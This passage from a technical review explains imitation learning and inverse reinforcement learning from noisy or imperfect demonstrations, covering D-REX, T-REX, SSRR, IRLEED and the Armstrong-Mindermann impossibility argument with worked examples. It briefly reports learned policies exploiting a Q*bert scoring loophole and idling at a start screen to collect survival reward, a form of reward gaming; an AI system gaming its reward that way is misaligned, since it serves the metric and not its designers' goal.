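Some recent methods create variation after recording ends. In *Beyond Validation Loss*, Sun, Simchowitz and Song (2026) studied clones that gradually lose variety during training. The clones' average success rate kept rising or levelled off, but they became less likely to succeed even once in several attempts from difficult starting positions. Sun and colleagues link this to overfitting on the limited set of demonstrations.

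The proposed remedy, JointAug, trains a second network to generate new pairs of observations and actions that resemble the recorded ones. The clone then learns from equal amounts of real and generated data. On five simulated manipulation tasks with 200 demonstrations each, JointAug prevented the late decline in the clone's chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, and it matched or improved the success rate for single attempts.

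Sun and colleagues compared JointAug, which changes observations and actions together, with PostBC, an earlier method that adds noise to the recorded actions but leaves the observations unchanged. PostBC also preserved variety, but it lowered the single-attempt success rate on some tasks. They think its disturbed actions may no longer suit the observations. In the drone example, PostBC would pair a position of 0 with movements such as +0.1 and −0.1, without showing how to return from the positions those movements lead to.

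*Adaptor* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses noise to prepare a robot for different human operators. The system infers what an operator wants from a rough movement and carries it out. During training, the method adds noise to recorded movements to imitate other people's habits, and the system learns to produce the original expert's actions. As in DART, the noise affects the input but not the target. But the noise is independent at each time step, whereas a real operator's habits, such as steering too far to the left, usually last for many steps.

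None of these methods records anyone recovering from a disturbance. A generator trained on clean drone recordings would produce more positions and movements near zero, but no evidence about the right correction. Sun and colleagues show that generated data can reduce overfitting, but it can't replace the missing recoveries in the worst cases that Simchowitz and colleagues describe.

### What IRL can learn from the disturbances

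Recoveries can also reveal preferences. A demonstrator might always stay on a path between a lawn and a pond. Clean recordings would show only that the path is at least as good as the alternatives. With injected noise, the demonstrator sometimes ends up on the lawn or at the edge of the pond. Suppose it steps straight back 60 per cent of the time from the lawn and 95 per cent from the pond's edge. The log-odds formula with β = 1 then gives returning an advantage of 0.41 from the lawn and 2.94 from the pond's edge. The learner can tell from these values that the pond's edge is much worse than the lawn.

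This works only if the learner treats the intended actions as the demonstrator's choices and includes the noise in its model of how actions lead to new states. Suppose that one step in ten along the pond's edge ends in the water, and that falling in gives a reward of −10. Walking there then has an expected reward of −1 per step, and a demonstrator who knows about the noise will keep away. A learner that has the intended actions but assumes they always succeed will infer a low reward for the edge itself, and a robot that never slips would then avoid a safe shortcut.

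A learner with no model of the noise treats the disturbances as the demonstrator's choices. If software changes 30 per cent of a demonstrator's "go" actions to "wait" in cell 3 of the corridor and 10 per cent elsewhere, maximum entropy IRL with a reward for each cell assigns cell 3 the highest reward, only because the experimenter added more noise there.

If the experimenter supplies the noise rate e, the learner can correct for it even when the recording contains only executed actions. Solving the earlier formula for the recorded waiting rate w gives the intended rate:

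u = (w − e)/(1 − 2e).

When the recorded waiting rate is 0.2 and the injected noise is 0.1, the formula gives an intended waiting rate of 0.125, assuming the demonstrator made no slips of its own.

Noise also causes errors in methods that match the demonstrator's states, even if the recording stores the intended actions. If the noise puts the demonstrator at the pond's edge in 5 per cent of all steps, a method that matches feature counts requires the learned policy to be there just as often. A policy without noise can do this only by choosing actions that lead there, so the method raises the inferred reward for the edge. Adding the same noise to the policy's actions during training would remove this mismatch.

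### Few direct experiments

Few experiments run IRL on demonstrations with deliberately injected noise. Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024) did so in *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*. They used trained programs to control simulated walking robots and added random noise to the action with probability 0.3 at each step. They recorded 10 demonstrations for each robot and inferred rewards with three adversarial methods. They then changed the robots' physical properties, such as body mass, and trained new policies on the inferred rewards.

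The experiment added noise to make the demonstrations more varied, and compared ways of keeping the inferred reward from depending on accidental patterns in the data. With changed body masses, the policy for the four-legged Ant robot averaged 581 when it used the reward from the standard method and 1,194 when a penalty made the reward smoother. The demonstrator scored 3,168. Because the body masses had also changed, these scores don't show how much the noise helped or harmed the inferred reward.

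Other studies add noise after the demonstrations are collected. *Receding Horizon Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) infers costs, which are negative rewards, from demonstrations without noise and then trains policies for noisy environments. All the methods it compares performed worse as a result. One explanation it offers is that a cost learned in a system without noise can't account for the long-term consequences of actions in a very noisy one. *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* (2020) adds noise to the learner's own policy instead.

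Studies of environmental disturbances provide some indirect evidence about the effects of added noise. Arora and Doshi report that disturbed demonstrations can lead some IRL methods to infer inaccurate reward weights, while other methods are more robust. *Online inverse reinforcement learning with unknown disturbances* (2020) treats such demonstrations as suboptimal and presents a method that accounts for this when estimating the reward.

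*Enhancing Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Encoding Dynamic Information in Reward Shaping* (2024) tested a simulated cart that balances a pole while random noise of unknown size disturbs it. The learner received 100 demonstrations at each noise level. The table gives average scores out of 1,000.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Demonstrator | Policy trained on the inferred reward |
|---|---|---|
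| 0.50 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.55 | 802 | 1,000 |
| 0.60 | 582 | 906 |
| 0.65 | 438 | 710 |
| 0.70 | 271 | 473 |

The learned policy did better than the demonstrator at the four highest noise levels, so the disturbances didn't prevent the method from inferring a useful reward. But the task is easy for IRL because the score depends only on how long the pole stays up. A reward with survival bias would also favour keeping it up, even if it contained little information about the demonstrator's preferences. The comparison also somewhat favours the learned policy because it uses that policy's best results.

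## Noise added to a clone in order to learn a reward

*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) introduces D-REX (Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation), which adds noise to a clone and infers a reward from how the clone's behaviour changes. D-REX uses a clone because it can repeat the task as often as needed, whereas adding noise to a demonstrator's actions, as DART does, means the demonstrator has to perform the task again. The method aims to produce a policy that is better than the demonstrations without anyone having to score or rank them.

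### From a ranking to a reward

D-REX builds on T-REX, a method that Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*. T-REX starts from demonstrations that someone has ranked from worst to best, and fits a reward under which better runs have higher totals. Let R(A) be the sum of the learned reward over the states in run A. The loss is

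L = −(1/|P|) Σ log [exp R(B) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B))],

where P is the set of pairs in which B ranks above A. If B's total is 2 higher than A's, the model gives B an 88 per cent chance of being better, and the pair adds 0.13 to the sum. If B's total is 2 lower, the pair adds 2.13.

D-REX produces the ranking itself:

1. Train a clone on the demonstrations.
2. Run the clone at several noise levels. At noise level ε, software replaces each of the clone's actions with a uniformly random one with probability ε.
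3. Label each run as better than every run with more noise.
4. Fit a reward to these labels with the T-REX loss, using short stretches cut from the runs.
5. Train a new policy to earn that reward through trial and error.

Anything that becomes rarer as noise increases tends to get a positive reward, and anything equally common at all noise levels gets little or none.

The third step assumes that noise makes the clone worse. Suppose the clone picks the best of n actions with probability b in every state. With noise, it picks a worse one with probability

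(1 − b)(1 − ε) + ε(n − 1)/n.

This increases with ε whenever b is greater than 1/n, that is, whenever the clone does better than random choice. With ten actions and b = 0.6, the share of mistakes rises from 40 per cent without noise to 90 per cent when every action is random. The formula treats all mistakes as equally bad and b as the same in every state, so it doesn't prove that the return always falls. In tests on two simulated robots and seven Atari games, Brown and colleagues found that the average return fell almost steadily as they added noise.

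The assumption fails in the corridor if the clone waits 60 per cent of the time. The clone then takes 12.5 steps to leave, while a program that chooses at random takes 10, so D-REX would rank the slower runs higher.

### When the new policy must beat the demonstrator

Brown and colleagues prove that the new policy has a higher expected return than the average demonstration if

J* − J_D > d + 2m/(1 − γ).

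J* is the best possible return under the true reward, J_D is the demonstrations' average return, and m is the learned reward's largest error in any state. The learned reward is a weighted sum of features, with weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. d is the largest difference, across all features, between a feature's expected discounted total under the new policy and its total under the optimal policy.

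With γ = 0.99 and true rewards between 0 and 1, returns range from 0 to 100. If the learned reward is off by at most 0.01 per state, the condition requires the demonstrator to fall short of the optimum by more than 2 + d. If it is off by up to 0.1, the shortfall must exceed 20 + d. A worse demonstrator is therefore easier to beat. The condition can't be checked in practice because it depends on the true reward, and it doesn't establish whether ranking by noise makes m small.

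They also show that, under simplifying assumptions, correctly ranking two random runs rules out about half of the remaining wrong reward functions, so seven such rankings would leave less than 1 per cent of the original wrong ones. But comparisons between noise levels are far from random, because each one compares the clone with a noisier version of itself.

### What D-REX achieved

The demonstrators in the D-REX experiments were partly trained programs. Brown and colleagues used one demonstration of 1,000 steps for each robot and ten demonstrations for each Atari game, and generated 100 noisy runs per task. The table gives average scores for the best of three training runs. For the games, it also gives the scores of a policy trained with a reward of 1 for every step it stayed alive.

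| Task | Best demonstration | Clone | D-REX | Reward for staying alive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 188 | −116 | 973 | not tested |
| Hopper | 1,168 | 944 | 2,072 | not tested |
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 1,269 | 7,220 | 5,584 |
| Breakout | 59 | 30 | 95 | 69 |
| Enduro | 134 | 83 | 248 | 0 |
| Pong | 14 | 8.6 | −9.5 | −5.3 |
| Q*bert | 850 | 1,014 | 22,544 | 17,074 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 530 | 801 | 1 |
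| Space Invaders | 930 | 427 | 1,123 | 624 |

D-REX beat the best demonstration on every task except Pong. Its Hopper scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of 1,574, and an adversarial imitation method scored higher on that task, at 2,700.

The Q*bert score comes from a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points, so it shows that the policy can score, but not that the learned reward matches the demonstrator's goal. Brown and colleagues don't explain the failure on Pong. In the earlier T-REX experiments, the reward learned for Pong favoured long games that neither side clearly won, and D-REX may have had the same problem.

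The comparison with the plain reward matters because D-REX is susceptible to survival bias. Comparing stretches of equal length can't determine whether a typical step should have a positive or negative reward, because a constant added to every step cancels out. In the Atari experiments, another formula mapped every reward to between 0 and 1, so each extra step added to the total reward.

On Beam Rider, Breakout and Q*bert, the plain reward was enough to beat the best demonstration, so D-REX's success on those games is weaker evidence that it learned the demonstrator's goal. Its success on Enduro and Seaquest is better evidence, because a player can prolong those games indefinitely by doing nothing, and the plain reward led to scores of 0 and 1.

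### How much noise separates two runs

In *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* (2020), Chen, Paleja and Gombolay object that a ranking records which of two runs had more noise but not how much more. They consider three runs with increasing noise and hold the total rewards of the least and most noisy runs fixed. The D-REX loss is then lowest when the middle run's total is exactly halfway between the other two, whether the noise levels are 0, 50 and 100 per cent or 0, 1 and 100 per cent.

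The proof treats the middle run's total as a number the learner can set freely. But D-REX's reward depends on the state, and a run with 1 per cent noise visits nearly the same states as one without. The network will therefore tend to give the two runs similar totals, even though the loss favours a larger difference.

Chen, Paleja and Gombolay then measured how performance depends on noise. They trained programs on five Atari games and five simulated robot tasks, added noise to their actions, and fitted an S-shaped curve to the returns:

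return = c/(1 + exp(−k(ε − x₀))) + y₀.

The four constants set the curve's height, steepness, and horizontal and vertical position. On average, the curve explained 99.6 per cent of the variation in return, compared with 81.2 per cent under D-REX's assumption. For example, with c = 1,000, k = −20, x₀ = 0.3 and y₀ = 0, the return is 998 without noise, 997 at 1 per cent noise and 18 at 50 per cent. The halfway rule would give about 499 for both noisy runs.

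SSRR fits the reward to a curve that relates score to noise level. It first uses adversarial IRL to learn a rough reward and a policy from the demonstrations. It then adds noise to the policy, scores the noisy runs with the rough reward and fits the curve to those scores. Finally, it trains a new reward so that each run's total reward matches the curve at that run's noise level. A variant called Noisy-AIRL also adds noise during the adversarial training, which makes the rough reward more reliable for noisy runs.

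The table shows the correlation between learned and true returns, averaged over five data sets. It separates the effect of the loss from the effect of the policy that produced the noisy runs.

| Task | D-REX loss, clone's runs | SSRR loss, clone's runs | D-REX loss, Noisy-AIRL runs | SSRR loss, Noisy-AIRL runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.845 | 0.883 | 0.860 | 0.941 |
| Hopper | −0.023 | −0.050 | 0.880 | 0.940 |
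| Ant | 0.621 | 0.649 | 0.199 | 0.970 |

Fitting the curve made little difference with the clone's runs. On Hopper, both losses failed with the clone's runs and worked well with the other runs, so the main problem was the clone's runs, not the missing noise gaps. On Ant, the large improvement required both the curve and the better runs.

Policies trained on the SSRR reward scored 2,853 on HalfCheetah, 3,298 on Hopper and 3,944 on Ant. Those trained on the D-REX reward scored 1,619, 1,574 and 2,185 respectively, and the demonstrations averaged between 1,085 and 1,157. For each method, Chen, Paleja and Gombolay chose from five learned rewards the one that correlated best with the true reward, which someone without the true reward couldn't do. They also taught a real robot arm a table-tennis stroke from five demonstrations. The arm succeeded on 75 per cent of its strokes, and those strokes returned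 the ball 32 per cent faster than the demonstrations did.

A learner could also use the sizes of the noise gaps without assuming a particular curve. ResponseRank, the method that Kaufmann and colleagues use with response times, needs only an ordering of pairs from weak to strong preference, and the noise gaps could provide that ordering. In their tests on simulated control tasks, they derived preference strengths from the true reward, so the results don't show whether noise gaps would work as well.

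### Correct rankings can still mislead

A correct ranking doesn't guarantee a good reward. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) construct an example with three actions, of which only the first has any true reward. One demonstrator always takes the first action and another always takes the third. Two more take the second action almost every time and the first very rarely. The learner is given correct rankings that place the other three demonstrators above the one who always takes the third action. If rewards can't be negative and must add up to 1, the loss is lowest when the second action, which has no true reward, gets all of the reward, because it makes up almost all of two of the three higher-ranked demonstrations.

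Kim and colleagues apply this result to D-REX because it uses the same loss. But their example leaves out the comparisons between the best demonstrator and the two middling ones. If those two take the first action 2 per cent of the time, adding both comparisons moves all the reward to the first action. D-REX normally compares runs across all its noise levels, although in the robot tasks it dropped pairs whose levels differed by less than 0.3. The example is therefore a stronger argument against incomplete rankings than against D-REX.

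### What researchers have built on it since 2025

In *SPLASH!*, Crowley, Serlin and colleagues (2025) adapted D-REX to capture-the-flag between teams of robot boats. They recorded 50 games in which a person chose manoeuvres such as "attack" and "guard" instead of steering directly. A clone of these choices won 99 of 100 simulated games against a standard opponent, while a clone of the low-level steering actions won 2. They then added noise to the manoeuvre clone by replacing some of its choices with random ones.

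SPLASH changes D-REX's ranking in two ways. First, it compares whole games. D-REX's Atari version only compares a stretch of a better run with an equally early or earlier stretch of a worse one, which favours rewards that rise as the game goes on, but a losing team's position gets worse over time. Second, SPLASH discards any pair in which the less noisy run has the lower score. The resulting reward rose and fell with the score much more clearly than D-REX's did. However, discarding pairs requires a known score, which D-REX was designed to do without. The paper also doesn't train a policy on the new reward. Crowley and colleagues chose not to use SSRR, partly because assuming an S-shaped curve could bias the estimated returns.

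*PROF* (Sun, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) uses noise to choose between reward functions that a language model has written as code. Half of each function's score is the share of recorded runs that it doesn't rate above an expert's run, allowing a small margin. The other half is the share of noisy copies of the expert's run that it rates below the original. The method matched or beat recent alternatives on many standard data sets.

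Unlike D-REX, PROF adds noise directly to the recorded observations and actions, without running a policy. The altered observations no longer follow from the altered actions, so a reward function that only penalises jerky records could do well on the noise half of the score.

*TROFI* (2025) uses the T-REX loss without adding noise. It learns a reward from a ranked part of a data set, then uses that reward to label the rest. *Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses differences between demonstrators instead of a ranking. It trains a network to predict which demonstrator produced each recorded action, then uses the predictions to estimate how skilled each demonstrator is and which actions are good. This method doesn't assume that bad behaviour looks like random noise, but it needs demonstrators of differing skill and a few answers from an expert.

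### A demonstrator who idles

Suppose a demonstrator has ten possible actions, including doing nothing, and idles in 35 per cent of steps, as the Minecraft players did. If a sampling clone copies that share, adding noise changes it to 0.35(1 − ε) + 0.1ε.

| Noise level | Share of idle steps | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 34.5% | best |
| 25% | 28.75% | second |
| 50% | 22.5% | third |
| 75% | 16.25% | fourth |
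| 100% | 10% | worst |

Higher-ranked runs contain more idling, so D-REX can learn to reward it. This is a deduction from the algorithm, not an experimental result. If the reward could depend only on idling and each step were independent, comparing 50-step stretches at 25 and 75 per cent noise would give an idle step a reward about 0.73 higher than any other step. In a real task, less noisy runs usually also make more progress, and the network may learn to reward progress instead. D-REX's reward depends on the state, so it can reward idling only if idling is visible in the state, for example as low speed or several identical frames.

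The direction of the effect depends on the number of available actions, not on whether the demonstrator meant to pause. With n actions, random choice idles with probability 1/n, so noise moves the clone's idle share towards 1/n. In the corridor, which has only two actions, noise would raise the idle share from 35 towards 50 per cent, and D-REX would tend to penalise the same pauses. When actions are continuous, as with a robot's motors, random choice almost never produces complete stillness, so noise makes idling rarer however often the clone idles.

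How the clone chooses actions also matters. In the Atari experiments, Brown and colleagues used a clone that always took the same action in a given state. If the demonstrator waits 35 per cent of the time in every state and takes one other action more often, such a clone never idles. Noise then raises its idle share from 0 to 10 per cent, and idling looks bad because it is more common in the runs ranked lower. If no other action is as common as waiting, the clone always idles. Random actions might then get it moving, so the noisier runs could be the better ones and the ranking would be reversed. Brown and colleagues had a related problem in which clones without noise got stuck, for example by failing to release a new ball in Breakout, so they used at least 2 per cent noise in the Atari games.

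They also found that the learned reward was often slightly positive for staying alive, and that the new policy sometimes stayed at the start screen, accumulating this reward. To fix this, they added four runs of 500 idle steps for each game and ranked them below everything else. SPLASH does the same.

The idling example shows how strong this remedy is. Suppose the reward has a single value for all idle steps, and the learner compares the five noise levels and the idle runs equally often. On average, the better run idles 12 percentage points more than the other when the comparison is between two noise levels, but 78 points less when the other is an idle run. The comparisons with idle runs outweigh the rest, so the learner gives idle steps a negative value.

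The added runs only show what happens when a player does nothing from the beginning, so a network that takes the whole screen as input could still penalise stillness at the start of a game and reward pauses later. The remedy also assumes that doing nothing is the worst option, and Brown and colleagues acknowledge that in very risky situations it may be the best.

Another remedy would be to draw the random actions from the demonstrator's overall action frequencies instead of a uniform distribution, so that 35 per cent of them would be idle too. The idle share would then stay at about 35 per cent at every noise level, and the ranking would provide little evidence for or against idling. With any remedy, a researcher can check whether the ranking favours idle steps by counting them at each noise level before fitting the reward.

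## What it takes to tell noise from intention

Suppose two people in another building each steer a robot through the corridor. One has a slow connection that loses a fifth of the "go" commands, and the robot waits whenever a command is lost. The other has a good connection but sometimes holds back because a side door might open into the robot's path. Both recordings contain only what the robot did, and in both it waits a fifth of the time. A robot that learns from the first operator should always go, while one that learns from the second should wait when a door seems likely to open.

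The arithmetic of slips showed that a longer recording can't separate a slip from an intended wait. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a more general version of this result that covers rewards, and argues that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help.

### The impossibility argument

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is the reward and the planner p is a function that turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The person's policy is π = p(R), and the learner has to work back from π to R. To make this as easy as possible, they assume the learner already knows the environment and the whole policy exactly.

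The first result is that every reward fits every policy. For any policy π and reward R, there is a planner p that ignores its input and always outputs π, so p(R) = π. The policy alone can't rule out any reward. A robot that knows nothing else about R also can't avoid the risk of a large loss by choosing its own policy carefully. Whatever policy it follows, there is some reward under which it loses at least half as much as the worst policy could lose under any reward.

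The table lists five pairs that fit the corridor recordings. Lost commands count as part of the planner because the recordings contain only executed actions.

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Chooses the best action, but a fifth of "go" commands get lost | Leaving quickly |
| Chooses the best action | Leaving quickly without hitting a door |
| Ignores the reward and follows the recorded policy | None |
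| Takes the action that pays most right now | 1 for whatever the recorded policy does |
| Takes the action that pays least right now | −1 for whatever the recorded policy does |

A preference for simple explanations does not exclude the last three pairs, although they look absurd. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Each absurd pair needs only a program for π and a few more lines. Applying p to R gives π for any pair that fits, so no such pair can have a program much shorter than the shortest program for π. The complexity of the absurd pairs is therefore within a small constant of the lowest possible.

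Preferring simpler explanations also fails to separate a reward from its opposite. Let −p be the planner that reverses the sign of its reward and then applies p. The pair (−p, −R) produces the same policy as (p, R) and takes only a few more lines to write. For the cautious operator, the reversed pair describes someone who wants delays and collisions and always picks the worst action for getting them.

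Finally, Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that the pair most people would accept as correct is much more complex than the absurd ones. A correct pair would have to specify the strength of every bias, such as how much an irrelevant number changes the price someone will pay for chocolate or for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, and the same person may change their mind, so a judgement about someone's rationality contains information that isn't in their policy.

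They conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" that observation alone can't supply, meaning beliefs about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

### Replies to the argument

Complexity depends on the programming language, so Armstrong and Mindermann limit their result to languages in which a few basic operations, such as reversing a sign, are short. A language could express the correct pair of planner and reward as a single symbol, but designing it for that purpose would require already knowing the pair. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that penalising long running times doesn't remove the problem. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex probably wouldn't either, because a program could use one absurd pair in some states and another in the rest.

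The conjecture is easier to dispute. A person's policy is complicated, and the shortest program for it might work by computing the person's real planner and reward. The correct pair would then be slightly simpler than the absurd ones, which need extra lines of code. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves a pair's probability, so a reversed pair that took 10 more bits would be 1,024 times less likely. This preference could be useful, but its size would depend on the programming language, and observing behaviour could not strengthen it because both pairs predict the same actions. This argument also assumes that people have a definite planner and reward to find.

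People often agree about what someone else wants, which Armstrong and Mindermann take as evidence that people share normative assumptions. In their example, Alice calls Bob's bet at poker. She may want his money and think her cards are better, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think his are better. We could find out by watching her play when she knows Bob's hand, but we would still be assuming that she roughly pursues her goals. We could also find out by inspecting the procedure in her head, if we knew which parts represented the cards and which represented Bob's behaviour.

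Watching someone in different environments can narrow down the reward if the learner knows the planner, but it doesn't rule out a reversed pair, which makes the same predictions as the original in every environment.

### Which errors a learner tolerates

In practice, a learner assumes a planner that may only approximate the demonstrator's. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives exact conditions under which this works. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality recovers the right optimal policies if the demonstrator takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. The operator with the slow connection meets this condition, because the robot goes in 80 per cent of steps. If the connection lost 60 per cent of commands, the learner would infer that waiting was best.

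To rank all policies correctly, and not just find the best one, the learner can be wrong only about β. With the maximum causal entropy model, it can be wrong only about the weight on randomness. In either model, a wrong discount factor or a wrong account of how actions lead to new states can make the ranking wrong.

In those results, a reward is either right or wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure how wrong it is by its distance from the true reward, which ranges from 0 if the two rank all policies identically to 1 if they rank them in exactly opposite order. They prove that, for any planner model in which the policy changes continuously with the reward, an arbitrarily small change in the observed policy can move the inferred reward by almost 1.

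For example, suppose that β is 1. The demonstrator goes 50.025 per cent of the time if going is better than waiting by 0.001, and 49.975 per cent of the time if waiting is better by 0.001. The two rewards are opposites, but it would take about a million steps to bring the standard error of the waiting rate down to the difference between these percentages. The distance between the rewards ignores how strong a preference is, so it is as large here as it would be if one option were far better, although a robot with the wrong reward would lose only 0.001 per choice. The theorem rules out a general guarantee, but it doesn't show that large losses are common.

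A slightly wrong discount factor γ can be more harmful. Suppose that entering a room gives a reward of −990 and leaving it one step later gives +1,000. With γ = 0.99, the two rewards cancel, so a learner that assumes this value can't tell from behaviour whether they exist. With γ = 0.991, the visit is worth 1, and multiplying both rewards by 100 makes it worth 100. Skalse and Abate prove that a nearly correct γ does not guarantee a nearly correct reward, however small the error in γ. The earlier paper had presumed that it would give one.

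The same applies to the lost commands if the learner treats them as part of the environment. If the reward is 1 when a command gets through and −4 when it is lost, the average reward is zero when the connection loses 20 per cent of commands and −0.25 when it loses 25 per cent.

These examples need rewards that happen to cancel, so a learner that can exclude such rewards may be safe. For example, if only one transition can have a nonzero reward, such as leaving through the exit, a wrong γ doesn't change which policies are optimal. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that under a correct Boltzmann or maximum causal entropy model, little ambiguity about the reward remains as long as the robot stays in the training environment.

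### Confidence scores and estimated skill

Someone can supply the missing assumption by scoring each recorded step with the probability that it came from a good policy. The clone then weights each step by its score. Suppose that 100 recorded steps contain 20 waits and 80 "go" steps. If each wait scores 0.1 and each "go" scores 1, the clone's waiting probability falls to 2/82, or 2.4 per cent. If the waits also score 1, the probability stays at 20 per cent.

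If only some steps have scores, a program can learn to predict the missing ones. But a predictor whose only inputs are the cell and the action would give the two operators' waits the same score, so its inputs would also need to include who was steering.

Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, object that confidence scores are often unavailable. Their method, IRLEED, estimates each demonstrator's skill from the recordings. Demonstrator i acts on the reward

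rᵢ = (θ + bᵢ) · f(s, a),

where θ holds the shared weights and bᵢ is a personal bias. Each demonstrator also has a precision βᵢ. At each update, the shared weights move by the sum over all demonstrators of

βᵢ × (feature counts in i's demonstrations − counts the model predicts for i),

so precise demonstrators have more influence.

In a grid world with 121 combinations of bias and randomness, IRLEED's policies did 30.3 per cent better on average than those from maximum entropy IRL. Beliaev and Pedarsani also combined recordings of human Atari players with those of a trained program. On Q*bert, IRLEED scored 9,336 with both sources and 8,049 with the program's recordings alone. The method it builds on, which treats all demonstrators alike, scored 8,182 and 8,092 respectively. The human recordings had different colours and frame rates from the test game, so the gain may partly reflect how well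 IRLEED handles mismatched recordings.

Beliaev and Pedarsani acknowledge that they can't guarantee IRLEED will recover the true reward. Suppose two demonstrators with the same precision act as if waiting were worth −1 and −3. A shared value of −2 with biases of +1 and −1 fits, but so does a shared value of 0 with biases of −1 and −3. IRLEED penalises large biases, so it favours −2. That choice is right if people's biases cancel out, but an error that everyone makes ends up in the shared reward. IRLEED would also give the two corridor operators the same estimates, because their recordings have the same statistics.

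### Learning biases across tasks

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) train a neural network to imitate the demonstrator's planner. They assume the demonstrator plans the same way in similar tasks. This doesn't rule out a planner that minimises reward, paired with the negated reward, which would produce the same behaviour. They therefore also assume either that the learner knows the reward in some of the tasks or that the demonstrator is close to optimal. In the second case, they first train the network on simulated optimal behaviour and then adjust the network and the rewards together.

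The experiments used 12 kinds of simulated demonstrator in grid worlds, including myopic and overconfident ones, with and without Boltzmann noise. Each method had 8,000 demonstrations. The table shows how much of the maximum reward a robot earned by planning with the inferred reward.

| Planner the learner used | Average of 12 | Optimal demonstrator | Boltzmann demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes optimality | 67.0% | 87.3% | 8.5% |
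| Network, assumes Boltzmann noise | 79.7% | 73.9% | 90.7% |
| Network, learned from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 91.4% |
| Network, learned from an optimal starting point | 86.4% | 88.5% | 91.3% |
| Network, learned with no starting point | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Exact planning, assumes optimality | 71.9% | 98.1% | 8.7% |

Without a starting point or known rewards, the method got almost no reward, as one would expect from the impossibility argument. With either, it did better on average than a method that assumed a fixed planner.

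Shah and colleagues were still cautious, because the network planned less accurately than an exact method. Exact planning earned 98.1 per cent of the possible reward for an optimal demonstrator and at least 87 per cent for every biased demonstrator without Boltzmann noise, so the network's inaccuracy often reduced the reward more than a wrong assumption about bias did. But exact planning failed badly with some noisy demonstrators, and a learned planner did much better in those cases. All the demonstrators were simulated, and real people may have different biases in different tasks.

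### Declared levels of skill

Kim and colleagues avoid modelling the planner. For each demonstrator k, someone declares a limit εₖ on how far the demonstrator's return falls short of the best possible. The learner keeps every reward that satisfies

best return under r − demonstrator k's return under r ≤ εₖ

for all demonstrators at once. Each new demonstrator can only shrink this set. If the declared limits are correct, the true reward always stays in it.

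Suppose there are three doors, rewards can't be negative and add up to 1, and the true reward is entirely behind door 1. Ann uses doors 1 and 2 equally often, and Ben uses doors 1 and 3 equally often. Each earns half the possible reward, so the limit on each person's loss is 0.5. If the reward were entirely behind door 3, Ann would lose 1, so her limit excludes that reward. Ben's limit similarly excludes a reward entirely behind door 2. Neither person is close to optimal, but together they exclude both rewards. They don't exclude a reward split equally between doors 2 and 3, because each would then lose only 0.25.

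Kim and colleagues prove two guarantees. One bounds the error by how close some mixture of the demonstrators comes to optimal behaviour, plus that mixture's declared limit. The other needs no near-optimal demonstrator. Call a reward wrong if the truly optimal policy would lose more than δ under it. For every wrong reward, there must be a demonstrator k and a comparison reward that makes the optimal policy optimal, such that

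- under the comparison reward, k's loss is within δ of the declared limit;
- the optimal policy's lead over k is larger under the wrong reward than under the comparison reward.

Under the wrong reward, k then scores more than εₖ − δ below the truly optimal policy, which itself scores more than δ below the best policy for that reward. So k falls short of the best by more than εₖ, and the learner therefore rejects the wrong reward.

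They tested this in a grid world with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the loss of the truly optimal policy under the inferred reward fell from 0.389 to 0.043. With maximum entropy IRL, it stayed almost constant, going from 0.564 to 0.550. They also trained a language model on arithmetic tasks with five demonstrators who could each use one of five tools. The learned scores were higher for a correct answer than for a nearly correct one in 70.2 per cent of cases on average, compared with 32.3 per cent for maximum entropy IRL.

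The guarantees depend on the declared limits. A limit that is too low can exclude the true reward, while one that is too high rules out few rewards. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while checking performance on separate data, but this requires another way to recognise good performance. In the corridor, setting a limit requires deciding whether the waits count as a loss. The operator with the slow connection takes an average of 0.25 extra steps per cell, while the cautious operator may lose nothing by waiting.

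### Separating the two operators

Changing the conditions can show whether a delay is noise or intention, which neither operator's recording can do alone. To work out what the cautious operator would do, suppose each step of delay adds a loss of c. At every step, the operator sees the current risk of going, measured as an expected loss x, which varies independently from step to step and is equally likely to take any value between 0 and M.

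The best rule is to go whenever x is at most some threshold t. At the threshold, going and waiting cost the same, so t must equal the cost of one delay plus the expected cost of facing the choice again:

t = c + E[min(x, t)] = c + t − t²/(2M).

This gives t = √(2cM), and the operator waits with probability

1 − t/M = 1 − √(2c/M).

If c is more than M/2, the operator never waits. With c = 1, a waiting rate of 20 per cent implies M = 3.125. The table shows what happens if the conditions change.

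| Change | Slow connection | Cautious operator |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% |
| Delay costs half as much | 20% | 43% |
| Delay costs twice as much | 20% | 0% |
| Risks are twice as large | 20% | 43% |
| All side doors are locked | 20% | 0% |

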